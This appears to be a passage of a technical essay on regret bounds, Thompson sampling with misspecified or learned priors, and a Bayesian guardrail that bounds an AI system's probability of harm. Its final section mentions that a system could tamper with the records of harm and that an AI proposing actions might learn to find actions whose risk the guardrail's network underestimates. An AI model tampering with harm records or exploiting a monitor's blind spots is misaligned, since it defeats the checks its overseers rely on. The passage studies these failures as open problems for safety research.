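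Regret is the expected total reward from always taking the best action, minus the expected total reward the controller earns. Frequentist regret is the regret in one fixed environment, so a frequentist guarantee has to cover the worst environment. Bayesian regret is an average over environments, weighted by the prior. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can judge the same Bayesian algorithm by either measure. For the 100 runs, they give very different pictures:

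| Prior probability that the new route is clear | Regret if it is clear | Regret if it is blocked | Bayesian regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the engineers equip many warehouses and the new route is clear in 1% of them, they lose only 0.6 successes per warehouse on average. But if they have a single warehouse and its new route is clear, they lose about 31 of 100. Engineers who rule out a clear new route get a Bayesian regret of zero, because the average gives no weight to the only case where the vehicle does badly.

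Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how the worst-case regret depends on the prior when there are two actions and two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a small prior probability p, the regret after T runs can grow in proportion to √(T/p). If p is close to 1, it grows at most in proportion to √((1 − p)T). They also constructed problems that reach these rates.

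A low weight therefore weakens the guarantee much more here than in a PAC-Bayes bound, where the weight enters only through its logarithm. Reducing the weight from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million multiplies the worst-case regret by 100, given enough runs. In Thompson sampling, a low weight also keeps the controller from gathering evidence. Engineers can make a learning method less sensitive to the prior by having it explore more, but it then gains less from a good prior. Liu and Li compared Thompson sampling with EXP4, a non-Bayesian method that also starts from weights on hypotheses. When they tuned EXP4 to benefit about as much as Thompson sampling from a good prior, a bad prior weakened its guarantee about as much too.

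Thompson sampling can have a frequentist guarantee if it starts from a broad prior. For K actions that either succeed or fail, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite a regret bound of order √(KT log T) over T rounds that holds in every environment. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that such results depend on broad priors, which ensure that the controller tries every action often enough.

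### A prior that is almost right

Engineers may have a prior that is close to the truth but not exact. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study tasks of H steps, each in a new environment. The true prior is the distribution from which these environments come, and the engineers assume a prior at a total variation distance of ε from it. If every action's average reward lies between 0 and 1, then

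loss in expected total reward from using the assumed prior ≤ 2H²ε

The loss is relative to Thompson sampling with the true prior. For H = 10 and ε = 0.01, it is at most 2 out of a possible 10. For H = 100 and the same ε, the bound is 200, which is uninformative because the vehicle can't lose more than 100. The bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2H).

The square of H appears because errors compound:

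1. After the same history, the controllers with the true and the assumed prior choose different actions with a probability of at most the distance between their updated beliefs.
2. After an unusual history this distance can be large, but averaged over the histories that the true prior produces, it is at most 2ε.
3. Over H steps, the probability that the two controllers ever act differently is therefore at most 2Hε.
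4. Once they have acted differently, the loss can be up to 1 in every step, or H in total.

With H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the controllers differ in at most 2% of choices at each step and in at most 20% of tasks, and the loss on each such task is at most 10. The two routes also illustrate step 3. The priors differ by only 0.01, but if the new route is blocked, a controller that rules it out never tries it, while one that gives it a 1% chance has a 63% probability of trying it within 100 runs.

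Simchowitz and colleagues show with an example that no general bound can be much better. In the example, only one of a very large number of actions gives a high reward, and the reward of an extra action reveals which one it is. The extra action is the best one with probability ε under the true prior, but never under the assumed prior. Thompson sampling only takes actions that could be best, so with the assumed prior the controller never takes the extra action and has almost no chance of guessing the good one. With the true prior, it takes the extra action with probability ε in each step, and once it has, it receives a reward of nearly 1 per step. The loss from using the assumed prior is about H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound.

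For H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this loss is about 0.4, because even with the true prior the controller earns only about 0.4 out of 10. A controller that took the extra action first would earn about 9. The bound on the harm from a wrong prior can therefore be small even when the controller performs poorly with the true prior.

The proof doesn't depend on the structure of bandit problems, so the bound also covers systems whose state changes with each action, as in control. The rewards must still be limited, because otherwise a controller with the wrong prior can drive the system into far worse states than the comparison controller would reach.

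### A distance that suits long tasks

Engineers can get a better result for long tasks by measuring the error in the prior with the KL divergence. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) proves a bound for actions whose qualities are independent draws from the same true prior:

regret per step ≤ √( K log K / 2T ) + √( (K/2) × KL(true prior‖assumed prior) )

where K is the number of actions and the KL divergence is that for a single action. Suppose there are two routes, each good with a true probability of 50%, and the engineers assume 51%. The total variation distance for the pair is about 0.01, so the bound of 2H²ε is uninformative for 100 runs. The KL divergence is 0.0002, which adds at most 1.4 successes to the regret over all 100 runs. The term for ordinary learning adds another 8.3.

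If the assumed prior gives zero probability to something that happens, as in the example with the extra action, the KL divergence is infinite and this bound is useless too.

The penalty per step for a wrong prior doesn't shrink as T grows. In most statistical problems, data eventually outweigh the prior, but a controller that avoids an action collects no data about it, so a mistaken belief about that action can persist.

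### Priors learned from earlier tasks

Engineers who face many similar tasks can estimate the prior instead of guessing it, a form of meta-learning. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026), whose guarantee requires a correct prior, points to this approach for cases where the prior may be wrong. In the procedure of Simchowitz and colleagues, the controller follows a fixed exploration plan in the first T tasks. The engineers then estimate the prior from the results, and the controller uses Thompson sampling with this estimate in later tasks. If the estimate lies within ε of the true prior with probability 1 − δ, the earlier bound limits the loss with the same probability.

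For actions that succeed or fail, the researchers assume that the success rates follow Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The number of tasks they need grows in proportion to

K² × log(K/δ) / ε²

Each task must include at least two tries of the same action. With only one run per obstacle field, for example, the engineers couldn't tell real differences between routes from chance.

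Longer tasks require a more accurate prior. To keep the guaranteed loss below a fixed share of the maximum reward, the prior's error ε must shrink in proportion to 1/H, where H is the task length, so tasks that are ten times longer require 100 times as many earlier tasks. The guarantee also requires more earlier tasks when the prior is Gaussian with unknown correlations between actions, because the number then grows with K⁴ instead of K², where K is the number of actions.

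The guarantee depends on the assumed family of priors and on tasks that are independent draws from one distribution. An experiment shows what happens when the family is too narrow. Each task had six actions and ten steps, and the average rewards of the actions were strongly correlated within two groups of three. A learner that estimated both averages and correlations from 5,000 tasks then performed about as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior. A learner that estimated only the averages and assumed independence levelled off at a much lower reward. Both soon did better than a controller with a fixed, wrong prior. (The published learning curves use the best length of the exploration phase at each point, chosen afterwards, so they are somewhat optimistic.)

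Another experiment had 20 actions and 16 possible tasks. Four of the actions could identify the task but never gave much reward. Thompson sampling never took them, even with the true prior. The knowledge gradient method, which chooses actions for the information they provide, did take them, and with the true prior it collected far more reward than any version of Thompson sampling. It did almost as well with a prior learned from earlier tasks.

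The guarantee for knowledge gradient is much weaker than the one for Thompson sampling. The version analyzed bases each choice on many random draws from the current beliefs, which multiplies the bound by 4,600 at the settings used. For ten steps, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 1 in 92,000, compared with 1 in 20 for Thompson sampling. These thresholds reflect only what was proved, and the method may be less sensitive to a wrong prior in practice.

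### A grain of truth

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a positive probability, however small. This is enough for some long-run guarantees. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe one that Aditya Gopalan and co-authors proved for finite sets of actions, observations and hypotheses. With high probability, the number of wrong actions Thompson sampling takes in T rounds is at most a constant plus a term that grows with the logarithm of T, so the share of wrong actions goes to zero as T grows.

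The constant depends on the prior and can be very large. If the new route is clear and its prior probability is 1%, the vehicle loses 49.5 successes on average, however many runs it makes. If the prior probability is one in a million, it eventually loses about 500,000. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but with the second, the vehicle will almost certainly not try the new route in its first 100 runs.

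This also explains why some researchers report that a wrong prior hardly matters while others report that it can be disastrous. *Active Exploration* points out that classical guarantees fix one environment and let the number of runs grow, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. Worst-case analyses choose a new environment for each number of runs, and the prior can give that environment less and less weight as the number grows. Simulations in which the prior is only mildly wrong also look reassuring. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested four families of priors. Regret varied more early on with some of them, but its long-run growth was about the same for all four.

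If a controller's prior has no grain of truth, meaning it gives the true environment zero probability, the controller can settle on the wrong action permanently. For example, a controller might consider only two hypotheses: either route A works 60% of the time and route B 40%, or the reverse. In fact, A works 60% of the time and B 90%. Runs on either route tend to support the hypothesis that it is the better one. If both hypotheses start with equal probability, the controller has about a 6% chance of settling on A, where it loses an average of 0.3 successes per run forever. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls such beliefs self-confirming. In other cases, the beliefs never settle.

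Long-run guarantees also assume that the controller can recover from its early mistakes. Suppose the new route leads over a ramp that may collapse. A vehicle that tries the ramp and falls learns that the ramp was unsafe, but is too damaged to use that information. To prevent such accidents, engineers have to limit the probability of harm before the vehicle acts.

### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

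Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a limit of this kind as a guardrail for AI systems. Before the system takes an action, the guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound is too high. Each hypothesis about the world assigns probabilities to observations and a probability of harm to each action. For the ramp, the current beliefs might be as follows:

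| Hypothesis | Current probability | Probability of harm on the ramp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 0.9% | 30% |
| D | 0.1% | 100% |

The average probability of harm is 0.55%. If C is true, the true probability is more than 50 times as high. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a cautious hypothesis that is still plausible.

The first result is for i.i.d. observations. It requires a countable list of distinct hypotheses that includes the true one with positive prior probability. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by its probability of harm and picks the hypothesis with the highest product. After some number of observations, the probability of harm under this hypothesis is always at least as high as under the true one, because the probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1.

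In the table, C has the highest product, so the bound is 30%. If D is true, this bound is false, and N comes later. The theorem doesn't give a value for N, so the engineers can't know whether they have enough data.

Observations are not i.i.d. when a controller chooses its actions based on earlier results. The probability of the true hypothesis may then never approach 1, as with a new route that the vehicle never tries. But Bengio and colleagues prove that it rarely becomes very small:

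With probability at least 1 − δ, the current probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior probability.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's current probability. The expected value of this reciprocal never increases from one observation to the next, a property that Liu and Li also rely on. By a version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences, the probability that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 10% and δ is 5%, its current probability stays above 0.5% forever in at least 95% of repeats.

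The guardrail uses this result as follows:

1. Sort the hypotheses by current probability, from highest to lowest.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses that remain.

If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the true hypothesis stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The result of step 3 is then a valid upper bound for every action at every time. The choice of α matters a great deal for the ramp:

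| α | Hypotheses kept | Bound on harm | Prior probability the truth must exceed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | A, B | 1% | 100% (no guarantee) |
| 0.004 | A, B, C | 30% | 8% |
| 0.0005 | A, B, C, D | 100% | 1% |

A simpler version of the bound takes the highest product of current probability and harm, then divides it by δ times the prior probability of the truth. With a prior probability of 10%, it gives 54% for the ramp, compared with 30% from the list.

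### In what sense the bound is frequentist

The 95% in this guarantee refers to repeated data from one fixed true hypothesis, with no averaging over the prior. If the true hypothesis has prior probability above α/δ, the procedure errs in at most a fraction δ of repeats. The guarantee is therefore frequentist, even though the guardrail computes it with Bayes' rule. The same is true of the Gaussian process bounds for unknown systems, except that they require a limit on the function's norm instead of a minimum prior probability for the true hypothesis.

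Setting this limit too low only makes the guardrail more cautious than necessary, but setting it too high can make the bound false. The limit is hard to choose because the engineers don't know which hypothesis is true. They could give a million hypotheses equal weight, so that the limit is correct as long as the truth is among them. But for 95% confidence, α would then have to be below 5 × 10^−8, and a hypothesis would stay on the list until its current probability fell to about one in 20 million. If the truth is missing from the list, no value of α gives a guarantee.

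Even a valid bound only limits the probability of harm for each action. If the guardrail allows actions with a 1% probability of harm, 25 such actions in a row cause harm with a probability of up to 22%.

### Bandits that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated bandit problem with ten actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward of each action, and all 1,024 possible lists had the same prior probability. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

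With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, though it sometimes had more explosions and sometimes fewer. If all 1,024 hypotheses are distinct, a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is very cautious.

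At larger values of α, the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for harmless actions. For actions with a 50% probability of harm, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The experiment also drew the hidden lists from the same uniform distribution that the guardrail used as its prior, so it shows how cautious the method is when the prior is correct but doesn't test a wrong one.

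### Open problems

Bengio and colleagues present their results as a template rather than a finished safeguard and name six open problems. One is excessive caution, because a hypothesis that fits all the data may still treat a harmless action as dangerous. They suggest that a mentor could reduce this caution by demonstrating safe behaviour. Another problem is that a hypothesis about the whole world is too large to work with. Bounds based on partial explanations might be easier to compute and might not need a prior that gives weight to one complete and correct model.

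The engineers also need a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues would like to start from descriptions in ordinary language and treat their ambiguity as part of the uncertainty. Even with a clear definition, the hypotheses "harm occurs" and "the system records harm" predict the same observations as long as the recording works, so no amount of such data can separate them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list. If the true hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper.

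The other three problems are computational. The guardrail needs the current probabilities of an enormous number of hypotheses and has to find a cautious one among them before each action. The researchers expect to train neural networks for both tasks, but these make errors, and the theorems assume exact probabilities. An AI system that proposes actions might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.
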